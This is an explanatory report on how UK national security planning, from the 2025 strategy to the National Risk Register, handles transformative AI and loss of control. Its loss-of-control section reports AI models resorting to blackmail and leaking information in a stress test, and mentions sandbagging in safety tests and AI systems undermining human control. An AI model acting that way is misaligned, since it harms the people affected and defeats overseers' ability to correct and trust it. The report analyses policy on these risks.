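# Transformative AI in UK national security planning

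## How the UK plans for national security, and what transformative AI means

National security planning is how a government prepares to protect a country against attack, disruption and coercion. In the United Kingdom, ministers set out their aims in a published strategy, officials score the most serious risks in a classified assessment, the armed forces plan for war, and specialist bodies study particular dangers. Since 2023 those dangers have included advanced AI, and the possibility that it changes society as deeply as industrialisation did, but within years rather than generations. Researchers call this transformative AI. British official papers rarely use the phrase (it occurs once in the National Security Strategy 2025), and when ministers talk about AI "transforming" the country, they usually mean a much smaller change.

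### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, an American funder that has since become Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The aim was to classify possible AI systems by their effect on the world rather than their resemblance to a human mind. A longer version of the definition gives three ways to qualify. AI systems could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. They could perform, at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or a technology built around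 AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky acknowledged that both versions leave plenty of room for judgment.

Readers tend to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" refers to. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which normally refers to a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, and the break that follows the first industrial revolution is much larger than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced. The UK government still uses the term in the looser sense. When Andy Burnham launched an AI Taskforce in July 2026, the month he became Prime Minister, he was expressing a hope for regional growth rather than forecasting a break in history.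 He spoke of "a new industrial revolution that drives good growth in every postcode", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to tidy up the word by splitting it into levels. At every level the change has to be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches and how extreme it is:

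- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, and a general rise in productivity is one sign of it. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- Radically transformative AI shifts the very measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

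Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches only the radical level. The narrow level still matters a great deal to a defence ministry, because AI could transform warfare before the change shows up in economic data. Nuclear weapons reshaped great-power conflict but did little for productivity, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought drone swarms might do something similar without any further technical advance.

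*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined transformative AI in purely economic terms, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work.

### Neighbouring terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effects on society. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and acknowledges that some experts reject the term. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. An AI that was good only at designing experiments might speed up science enough to transform society without being general. An AGI that was too expensive to run, or that governments tightly restricted, might change very little for a time.

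Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, uses the term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

British officials prefer the term "frontier AI", which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The models it covers therefore change every few months. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023, justifies the preference on the grounds that a model's risk comes from its capabilities and how people use it, and that a model can be dangerous while lagging behind humans at many tasks. This argument is sound, but a department can follow it and write at length about frontier AI without asking what it would do if AI came to match people at most work.

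In recursive self-improvement, engineers use one AI system to write code, produce training data and run experiments for its successor, which is better at that work, so the next system arrives sooner. People can continue choosing the experiments and checking the results for a long time, but the term applies in its full sense once AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. In 2023 the Government Office for Science identified only possible first steps, such as models that generate training data or give feedback while another model trains. If planners assumed that research moved at a human pace, their forecasts would predict advances too late. Fewer people, even inside the companies, would understand the newest system. The process would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and nobody knows how much these needs would slow it.

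Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described two routes to it. On the passive route, people stop supervising because the systems are too fast or too opaque, because staff trust automated decisions too much, or because competitors who automate more are winning. On the active route, the systems undermine control, which may be because someone designed them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with what their makers intended. The Library cited a stress test in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company, and some models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. Models might also deliberately underperform in safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The amount of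 harm would depend on what the system could access, such as weapons or financial systems. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the Security Service (MI5), had raised the subject as a security concern in October 2025, saying that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

### Why AGI is a security problem

The best-known account of what transformative AI means for national security is Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, which was testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Jim Mitre, of RAND, a research organisation with long experience of defence questions, asked the subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. He drew the testimony from a paper he wrote with a colleague, Joel Predd, in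 which they sort the dangers under five headings.

A "wonder weapon" would give one side a sudden and decisive advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single strike removes the enemy's ability to hit back in kind. "Systemic shifts" are slower changes in the balance of power, for instance in whether forces that hide can beat forces that search, or whether large numbers beat precision. Here Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it. "Empowered nonexperts" are people whom an AI coaches through making malware or another dangerous weapon. Mitre adds that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, although AI agents that carry out tasks may narrow that gap. "Artificial entities" refers to the loss-of-control problem,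 in which an AI acts as an independent player in world affairs. "Instability" comes from the race itself, because a state that believes its rival is close to AGI may strike or arm early, even if it is wrong.

The problems on the list have different implications for Britain. A wonder weapon would probably appear first in the United States or China, so Britain would be affected as an ally or a target. A middle-sized power is better able to adopt AI than to develop such a weapon first, so British choices matter most for systemic shifts. Nonexperts empowered by AI threaten every country, and they add to the work that the police and intelligence agencies already do.

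NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an account of a talk by Mitre, includes the warning that progress on one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, a government that speeds up its own laboratories because it fears a rival's wonder weapon intensifies the race that produces instability. The list does not indicate how likely each problem is. Every heading rests on what AGI "might" or "could" do, so the list can help planners find gaps in a plan but not decide which gap to fill first.

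### Who plans what

The Prime Minister chairs the National Security Council, a Cabinet committee that dates from 2010. Decisions by Cabinet committees bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that a National Security Secretariat prepares the Council's weekly meetings and follows up its decisions. The UK government's list of members under Burnham includes the Chancellor, the foreign, home and defence secretaries, the Attorney General and the security minister. It does not include the AI minister, though the Council can invite others when the agenda calls for it.

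The Cabinet Office coordinates the other government departments. It produces the National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register, scoring each risk by likelihood and impact. The Ministry of Defence plans the armed forces and decides how to use AI in weapons, intelligence and command. The Government Office for Science gives ministers scientific evidence and looks further ahead, which is why it wrote scenarios for AI in 2030.

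Older documents may refer to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. It was created in February 2023 and held the AI brief until Burnham broke it up in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, science to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and online safety to the culture department. Cyber policy also went to the culture department, and The Record, a cyber security news service, noted that this separated AI security from the cyber brief for the first time. DSIT had also housed a Central AI Risk Function, which coordinated work on AI risks across government. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet lists no new home for it.

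Opinion on the change is divided. Moving AI next to the Prime Minister gives it political weight that a young department could not. But Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, argued that AI policy now sits in so many places that perhaps nobody can grasp the whole. Ball also found it unclear how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. The new AI Taskforce, which Narayan leads and the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance chairs, has a remit to improve public services and raise growth, and was not founded to work on security. Burnham partly addressed these problems on 30 November 2026 by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by himself, to pursue the benefits and manage the dangers together.

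The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK's national security system that tests frontier models. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that progress was speeding up, with profound implications for jobs and national security. Sunak launched it that November as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on keeping them aligned with human intentions. AISI describes itself in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the largest government team in the world devoted to AI safety and security. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about eight times the $10 million a year that its American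 counterpart receives. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that her greatest worry is how fast the technology is moving relative to the governments that have to respond to it.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Most of this system developed around risks that officials can score. For a river flood, records of past water levels might let planners put the chance of a severe flood in some town at 1 in 100 a year and the damage at £2 billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of £20 million a year, which planners can compare with the cost of a barrier or a similar estimate for a power failure. The estimates of probability and damage may be rough, but experts broadly agree on how to improve them.

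Experts disagree widely about when transformative AI might arrive. Those whom the Government Office for Science consulted in 2023 gave dates for the first AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Surveys between 2011 and 2022 gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. Negele and colleagues, writing at the end of 2025, found 2030 to 2040 plausible, or possibly earlier. If one adviser puts the chance of AGI within five years at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent, their estimates of the expected loss will differ twentyfold even if they agree on the size of the loss, which is itself in dispute. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where they cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. More forecasting helps only a little. The Government Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", partly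 because a forecast may miss what happens when people combine several AI systems, or how regulation and public attitudes affect AI's development.

Under deep uncertainty, planners need tools that do not depend on an agreed probability. They can write several different futures and stress-test a policy against each, looking for one that works tolerably in all of them even if it is ideal in none. They can also rehearse, as in the exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), where participants face an acute AI crisis under a simulated National Security Adviser and have to work out what it means. And they can prepare for particular contingencies. Mitre recommends having plans ready for a loss of control and for a technological surprise by China.

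One drawback of these methods is that the Treasury cannot work out from a scenario how much to spend on AI and how much on floods. Some numerical estimates are still possible under deep uncertainty. Karnofsky thought that high uncertainty was the only defensible position on timing, but he still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, and was much more confident that it was at least 1 per cent. People who will never agree on a central estimate can still agree that a minimum like that justifies preparation. Warning time is a harder problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether radical change would follow milder stages or arrive without them. If it arrived without them, a government that waited for warning signs would act too late.

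### AI capability in late 2026

Official descriptions of AI go out of date quickly. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science described AI agents that frequently got stuck in a loop and models that could fail at very simple mathematics. Two years later, in an account that is itself now a year old, Negele and colleagues described systems that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and could restructure entire codebases on their own, but still invented facts and handled long projects badly.

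By 30 November 2026, concern had shifted to AI that builds AI. That day, Burnham cited a letter from AISI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter said that AI companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models, and that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI said it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had helped the attackers who forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* was slightly more cautious about that attack, saying that investigations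 were still under way and that the case for AI's involvement was based on the attack's speed and nature.

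## The National Security Strategy 2025

The *National Security Strategy 2025*, published by Keir Starmer's government on 24 June 2025, is Britain's main public statement of security policy. It covers subjects ranging from nuclear submarines to people smuggling, and ministers meant it to last until the next general election, which could come as late as 2029. Its only reference to transformative AI is two words in brackets, which is less than an earlier government wrote about AGI in 2021.

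### Earlier papers, 2021 to 2023

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT was released, was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It dealt mostly with the economy and regulation, but it included a passage on AGI. Ministers admitted that AGI could sound like science fiction and said their first concern was the economic and social effect of systems already in use. They still committed to taking seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" (misaligned) AGI and the unforeseeable changes it would bring.

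The passage came with several commitments. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a check of the government's technical expertise. Officials would track progress in AI more precisely and promptly. Ministers would use the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them intervene in company takeovers, against a small number of worrying actors. Central government would also work with the security agencies to treat both narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue". These were all promises to watch and assess, and did not cover what the government would do if AGI turned out to be close.

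The same document's approach to regulation fitted badly with this. The UK government relied on existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, partly because AI's harms are often familiar ones in a new form and depend on how it is used. Ministers were reconsidering the arrangement and promised to publish a white paper on AI's risks in early 2022. A financial regulator can deal with an unfair lending algorithm, but a general system would fall within every regulator's remit at once, and ministers acknowledged that some issues could fall between remits.

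Two wider reviews of security and foreign policy directly preceded the 2025 strategy. Boris Johnson's government published the first, the Integrated Review, on 16 March 2021 under the title *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*. It had promised the most radical reassessment of Britain's place in the world since the Cold War, according to *UK Integrated Review Refresh* by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The review's main theme was competition between states, with Russia as the acute threat and China as a power willing to use every means it had.

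Rishi Sunak's government revised the 2021 review two years later. In his foreword to the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), Sunak wrote that the first review had anticipated some, but not all, of the turbulence since 2021. The government said the shift towards a more competitive world with several centres of power had come "more quickly and definitively than anticipated". *Government publishes Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, reported that the largest new financial commitment was £5 billion for defence. The episode is a useful precedent for AI because officials had correctly identified a trend but misjudged its speed, and they took two years to correct the document.

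AI's extreme risks got far more attention that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A UK government paper from the time of the summit reported that debate about whether and when AGI might arrive had intensified, and it presented five scenarios for AI in 2030. It also said that models would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before they could work as truly autonomous agents. Planners could have treated progress in these areas as warning signs.

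### AI in the 2025 strategy

The National Security Strategy 2025 uses the phrase "transformative AI" once, without defining it, in a paragraph about competition between states in science and technology. The UK government expects quantum computing, engineering biology and AI to speed up innovation and improve prosperity, health, education and security, while countries compete harder for energy and critical minerals. The frontrunners could achieve "technological predominance", especially if they gain a first-adopter advantage in the most promising fields, "such as transformative AI". The terms "AGI" and "loss of control" do not appear in the strategy.

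The meaning of the term has clearly shifted, although two words in brackets cannot support much interpretation. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, which would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. The strategy treats it as one of several fields that a country may enter early or late. A reader who took the term in Karnofsky's sense would expect the paragraph to discuss what such a transition might do to a country's economy, armed forces and government. Instead, it predicts that innovation will outpace international regulation, safety standards and law enforcement, and then discusses how countries will promote national champions.

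The word "adopter" is a sensible choice for a country of Britain's size, given Mitre's point that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than inventing it.

The strategy's clearest commitment to prepare for dangers from AI is in the part on security at home. The government wrote there that it must develop new measures to anticipate and prepare for risks from scientific developments, "such as in the fields of AI or biology", which could interact with other threats. It then set out a programme for biology that includes more than £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres, a "Biothreats Radar", a consortium for microbial forensics, and up to £520 million for manufacturing tests, treatments and vaccines in Britain. There is no equivalent programme for AI, which that part of the strategy next mentions as a consumer of electricity.

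### The three AI pillars

The main passage on AI comes much later, in the part on sovereign and asymmetric capabilities. An asymmetric capability is a specialised strength that lets a smaller country hold its own against rivals with more money and people. The national security agenda for AI has three pillars:

- National capability covers data, research, investment, talent and regulation. The government promises AI Growth Zones, where data centres get easier access to power and planning permission, and names one site, at Culham in Oxfordshire, with a 100-megawatt data centre that it hopes will grow to 500. It also counts on a new Sovereign AI Unit, a twentyfold increase in sovereign computing power by 2030, and £25 million of fellowships to bring AI researchers from overseas.
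- Adoption covers business, public services, defence and the security agencies. The government promises an AI Adoption Fund for high-growth sectors, without giving its size, and support for a market in AI assurance, in which independent firms check other companies' systems.
- Understanding of security risks rests on two existing bodies. The government will maintain AISI and make sure that it can attract and keep staff, and it will build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its technical authority on cyber security.

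The £25 million for fellowships is the only sum in the strategy that goes to AI alone.

The strategy places regulation under national capability rather than risk. There is a case for this, since companies may prefer to invest where the rules are clear, but it leaves the risk pillar with no way to compel developers to act. Under that pillar, AISI studies models and the NCSC gives advice. The pillar sets no capability threshold for action and names no one to decide how to respond if AISI found something alarming. Its stated aims are to build trust, ensure safe adoption, manage economic disruption and unlock opportunities. "Manage economic disruption" is the only phrase in the agenda that points towards transformative AI in the economic sense, and no policy accompanies it.

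### What "radical uncertainty" refers to

In the strategy, the government uses the phrase "radical uncertainty" six times, including once in a heading. The phrase describes the international order, not the similar-sounding "deep uncertainty" that planners face over AI. Competition between great powers, authoritarian aggression and extremist ideologies are reshaping that order, and the government does not know when it will settle or on whose terms. The government treats technological change as something that makes the resulting shocks worse.

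Starmer wrote in his foreword that technology was transforming both war and domestic security, and two sentences later declared "an era of radical uncertainty". He did not mention AI. In the main text, the government is fairly confident about how AI will develop. It writes that AI "will" accelerate innovation and bring benefits, and treats which countries will lead as the open question. The strategy sets out no alternative futures, such as one in which progress stalls or one in which it moves too fast for ministers to follow.

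The strategy also relies mostly on ordinary planning methods. It gives one account of the world and one framework for responding. The exception is a promise of annual national exercises to test how prepared the whole of society is. Such exercises help when people cannot agree on how likely an event is. The government did not say whether any of them would include AI.

Ministers also ranked the threats despite radical uncertainty. They adopted the judgment of the Strategic Defence Review, published earlier in June 2025, that Russia is the most acute threat, and set spending priorities accordingly.

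### The 5 per cent pledge

At the NATO summit in June 2025, Britain and its allies agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, with 3.5 per cent of GDP for core defence and 1.5 per cent for wider security and resilience. British GDP is about £3 trillion, so the full pledge would be roughly £150 billion a year today. Defence spending was £64.5 billion in 2024. The government planned to spend 2.6 per cent of GDP on defence from 2027, including extra money for the intelligence agencies.

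The sums below all appear in the strategy. They cover different periods, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| Dreadnought nuclear-armed submarines | £31 billion, plus a £10 billion contingency |
| Support for Ukraine | £18 billion committed in total |
| Nuclear warheads | £15 billion in this Parliament |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | £4 billion |
| National Biosecurity Centres | more than £1 billion |
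| Border Security Command | more than £150 million over two years |
| Quantum technologies | £121 million for 2025–26 |
| Arctic research, including early warning of climate tipping points | £81 million |
| Fellowships for AI researchers from overseas | £25 million |

The table understates what the state spends on AI. The strategy does not give the budgets of AISI or the computing programme. Some of the £86 billion that the government has committed to research and development will also go to AI, and some of the £4 billion for autonomous systems will go to AI in weapons. Even so, the strategy gives a funding figure for early warning of climate tipping points but not for early warning of dangerous AI.

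The strategy divides its space similarly. Three of the six paragraphs on defending British territory concern migration, smuggling and border control. Seven paragraphs cover rebuilding the defence industry, and Russia and Ukraine recur throughout. The core of the AI agenda takes up three paragraphs and a box. This weighting is easy to defend, because Russia was waging a war in Europe and sabotaging targets in NATO countries, and the security services had disrupted 43 late-stage terrorist plots between 2017 and 2024. No AI system had done comparable harm to Britain by the middle of 2025.

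The threats at the top of the list did not get detailed plans either. In RUSI's *National Security Strategy*, a 2025 collection of reactions from six of its experts, Neil Melvin complained that the government acknowledged difficult choices but said little about what they would mean in practice. Matthew Savill pointed out that defence spending would rise too slowly to match the strategy's dark tone, and that there was still no national defence plan. None of the six mentioned AI, although one specialises in cyber security and technology.

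### AI as a prize

The National Security Strategy 2025 mostly treats AI as a competition to win. Its one mention of transformative AI is about predominance. The AI agenda appears under the heading "Pursue asymmetric advantage" and is introduced as a way to maximise Britain's value to its allies. The strategy also lists AI with the Arctic and space as arenas of competition. It even calls AISI, which studies what can go wrong with AI, a "prime example" of the shift to asymmetric advantage, because AISI has recruited talent from outside the public sector.

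The strategy also covers risk, but only in single sentences, whereas the competition has an agenda and targets. The government promised new measures to prepare for risks from AI and admitted that safety standards would lag behind. It warned that some new technologies would reach a wider range of hostile actors and unsettle older ideas of deterrence. In the conclusion, it asked the private sector to help keep "human security" at the forefront of AI.

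Comparing the strategy with Mitre's five security problems of AGI shows more precisely what is missing. The strategy covers slow shifts in the balance of power well, since adoption is one of its three AI pillars. Its remark about frontrunners gaining predominance touches on the problem of a sudden "wonder weapon", and its passage on hostile actors covers non-experts whom AI might help to build weapons. It does not address AI systems that act outside human control, or whether the race for advantage could itself be dangerous. A government that sees AI mainly as a prize has little reason to ask whether the race is dangerous, because the danger would be an argument against competing harder.

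### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a body of MPs and peers that scrutinises security policy, opened an inquiry into the strategy in the month it appeared and reported on 27 March 2026. Witnesses broadly agreed with the government's account of the threats. The Committee's main complaint was the gap between what ministers had promised and how they intended to deliver it.

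The Committee found accountability especially weak. Under the "Lead Government Department" model, one department takes charge of planning for each serious risk. But the Committee could not tell which departments were responsible for which parts of the strategy, apart from the security minister's role in the Home Office. It had also been unable to question the National Security Adviser in public, although its predecessors had done so in every previous Parliament. It asked the government to publish an addendum naming the minister responsible for each commitment, and to report progress every year.

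The Committee wanted a minister from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then held the AI brief, at its final evidence session in January 2026. The department declined, arguing that each department should lead on the technology questions within its own remit. The Secretary of State later agreed to appear, but the two sides could not find a date before the report came out. The department's argument is reasonable for technology in general, but for AI it meant that the ministry in charge of AISI sent nobody to explain the third AI pillar, and that there was no obvious minister to ask who would handle a danger spanning several remits.

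The Committee focused on the 1.5 per cent funding target for security and resilience, which the government expected to reach by 2027, eight years ahead of the wider pledge. Darren Jones, the Cabinet Office minister who oversaw national security policy across government, told the Committee that the 2027 figure would cover "things that we are currently doing", with additional capability to follow in later years. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had also concluded from government statements that meeting the target would require no increase in total spending. The Committee thought meeting it would be a limited achievement if it added nothing to what the 2025 Spending Review had already allocated.

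The complaints about delivery were similar. Industry witnesses wanted timelines, which the Strategic Defence Review included but the strategy largely lacked. The Committee accepted that the government might have private milestones and good reasons for not publishing them, but Parliament cannot hold ministers to a schedule it has not seen. The Committee also criticised the government for having no written definition of a "sovereign capability".

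The Committee said much less about AI. Early in its report, it named three developments that had challenged the assumptions behind British and European security: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, rapid progress in AI and other frontier technologies, and America's turn away from Europe. Russia and the United States each got a section with conclusions and recommendations, but AI did not. The Committee did warn about misinformation and data exploitation through DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and asked ministers to consider AI-enabled harms when they sign agreements with China. It also mentioned AI when discussing military technology, skills and sovereignty. The report contains nothing on AGI or loss of control. The oral witnesses included a leading computer scientist, Sir Nigel Shadbolt, and a former chief scientific adviser for national security, Sir Anthony Finkelstein, but nobody from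 AISI or a frontier AI company.

The omission is odd because the Committee considered other worst cases. It told ministers to prepare for a crisis in which Europe could not rely on American support. It also quoted Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, who advised starting from worst-case assumptions about China and working back. Had the Committee applied the same method to AI, it would have asked what Britain should do if an ally's laboratory lost control of a model, or if AI gave one state a decisive lead.

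### The government's reply

The government replied on 1 June 2026, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published the reply on 24 June. The government agreed with many of the recommendations but declined those that would have made scrutiny easier. It had assigned each of its objectives to a lead department and supporting departments, which report on progress from time to time, but it did not publish the assignments or name the ministers responsible. It offered to update the Committee in public sessions, or in confidential ones where appropriate, and reserved the right to decide which minister should appear.

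Ministers repeated that they expected to reach 1.5 per cent by 2027. They used NATO's definition, which covers protecting infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. This definition is broad enough for much existing AI spending to count towards the target. Ministers also rejected a strict definition of sovereign capability, arguing that a published list would date quickly and might reveal vulnerabilities.

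Ministers mentioned AI once in their own words in the reply, citing a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund as evidence of growing national strength. They did not respond to the Committee's point about AI-enabled harms. Their list of Chinese threats includes cyber attacks, espionage and the repression of Hong Kongers in Britain, but not AI. Burnham reorganised the departments a month later, so the unpublished assignments for AI must have needed revision almost at once.

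### Whether the extreme cases belong elsewhere

A defender of the strategy could reply that it was not the place to discuss AGI. National security strategies are umbrella documents, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy noted that the detail on delivery lies in accompanying papers. Louise Marie Hurel, the cyber and technology specialist among the RUSI experts, made a similar point about cyber. Every national security strategy since 1998 has mentioned it, almost always in broad terms, and the detail belongs in a separate National Cyber Strategy. By 2025 the government also had its 2030 scenarios, a classified risk assessment and AISI. Some of the silence could be deliberate secrecy, as with the audit of relations with China that the government completed in 2025 but did not publish.

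However, the comparison with cyber does little to help the defence. The UK government said a new National Cyber Strategy was coming, and it referred readers to the Biological Security Strategy for biological threats and the Strategic Defence Review for war. On AI, it said only that the strategy drew on various strands of work, including work on AI, and it did not mention the 2030 scenarios. An umbrella document can also name an extreme case without planning for it, and ministers wrote openly about a direct attack on Britain, war between major powers and future pandemics. Secrecy can hardly explain the lack of a similar sentence on AGI, since earlier governments published a passage on it in 2021 and discussed it again in 2023.

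Officials may have agreed in private to handle the extreme cases elsewhere, but the strategy contains little evidence of this. More likely, AGI did not seem pressing to the people drafting it in early 2025. It evidently did not seem pressing to the RUSI experts who criticised the strategy, or to the Committee nine months later.

In the government's reply of June 2026, ministers told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that they are "transparent by default" about the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and that they publish its contents in the National Risk Register except in a small number of highly sensitive areas. If officials have included an extreme AI scenario in the classified assessment, it should normally appear in the public register.

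## The National Risk Register and the classing of AI as a chronic risk

The public register has no entry for an extreme AI scenario, such as a failure to control AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do. The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (14 July 2026), covers 95 risks, from pandemics and power cuts to an attack on a NATO ally. These are "acute" risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. Officials class AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow and continuing pressure like climate change, and they assess chronic risks in a separate document that contains no probabilities.

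The classification affects how the government handles a risk. Chronic risks get policy work, whereas every acute risk has a lead department that must plan for it, and officials check the country's readiness against the worst-case scenarios. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a review of this kind that covered 23 response capabilities, with a team appointed to challenge the findings.

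### From scenario to score

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives a full public account of its method for assessing risks, which officials also use for the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials first ask departments, the devolved governments, government scientists, universities and industry what could go wrong. Each risk taken forward gets an owner, normally the department that handles the subject day to day. Officials aim for a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, on the theory that a country prepared for mass casualties, contaminated land and long power cuts can cope with many events that cause them, including events nobody listed.

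The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk once officials have discounted "highly unlikely variations". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the examples of a pandemic of an unknown disease in which half the population falls ill, and a river flood that leaves a large urban area under water for two weeks and without electricity and telecommunications for longer. Officials give no numerical cut-off for "highly unlikely". They can hardly mean the 5 to 25 per cent chance that British intelligence analysts use the term for, because many scenarios in the register are less likely than that. The choice of scenario matters a great deal because only that version of the risk gets a score.

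The next step is to estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, which departments assess using data and models, and two years for malicious acts, because those threats can change much faster. For an attack, analysts judge how much someone wants to carry it out, whether they are able to, and how exposed the target is, then combine these judgments into one percentage.

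The risk owner scores impact from 0 to 5 under each of seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine the scores into one number. The bands for likelihood, deaths and cost are as follows.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
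| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Likelihood and impact are scored separately, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Both scales rise steeply, with the upper limit of each band for likelihood or deaths about five times that of the band below.

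Outside experts challenge the scores and point out where the evidence is thin. Officials then plot each risk as a dot on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. On the page for each risk, lines from the dot show how uncertain the scores are.

Attacks are assessed over two years and accidents over five, which complicates the like-for-like comparison that officials say the common scale allows. A 5 per cent chance is about 2.5 per cent a year over two years, but about 1 per cent a year over five. A cyber attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely this year as a flood with the same percentage.

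### A cyber attack on the water supply

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises an example of the method, a scenario that officials added in July 2026. An attacker gets into the computers that run a water company's physical equipment, known as operational technology, and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control its systems. A large population suffers major disruption to its water and sewerage, some people fall ill or die, and recovery takes several months.

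Because the attack is deliberate, its likelihood is assessed over two years. The officials who own the risk judged that likelihood to be 5 to 25 per cent, a score of 4. They judged the impact to be moderate, a score of 3, which on the published scale corresponds to 41 to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The dot is therefore in the fourth column and third row. The death figures are indicative, because a risk can also receive its score under other headings, such as disruption to essential services. Attacks on data centres and on police systems, which officials added at the same time, have the same scores.

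An accidental failure of the water supply scores higher, at 5 for impact. It was in the lowest band, at 1, in the January 2025 edition, but officials raised it after further analysis found far more serious effects on essential services than they had expected. Emergency planners have dealt with water failures for generations, yet their estimate moved four bands in eighteen months, so an impact score for something that has never happened would be even less reliable.

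Some dots also represent several risks, because officials group similar scenarios and plot their average when the details are sensitive. In 2025 the group "cyber attacks on infrastructure" scored 4 for likelihood and 3, or "moderate", for impact. That average includes an attack that, according to The Record, could shut down the entire electricity transmission system, instantly cutting power to everyone without a backup generator. An accidental failure of the same system scored 5 for impact.

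### What the top band hides

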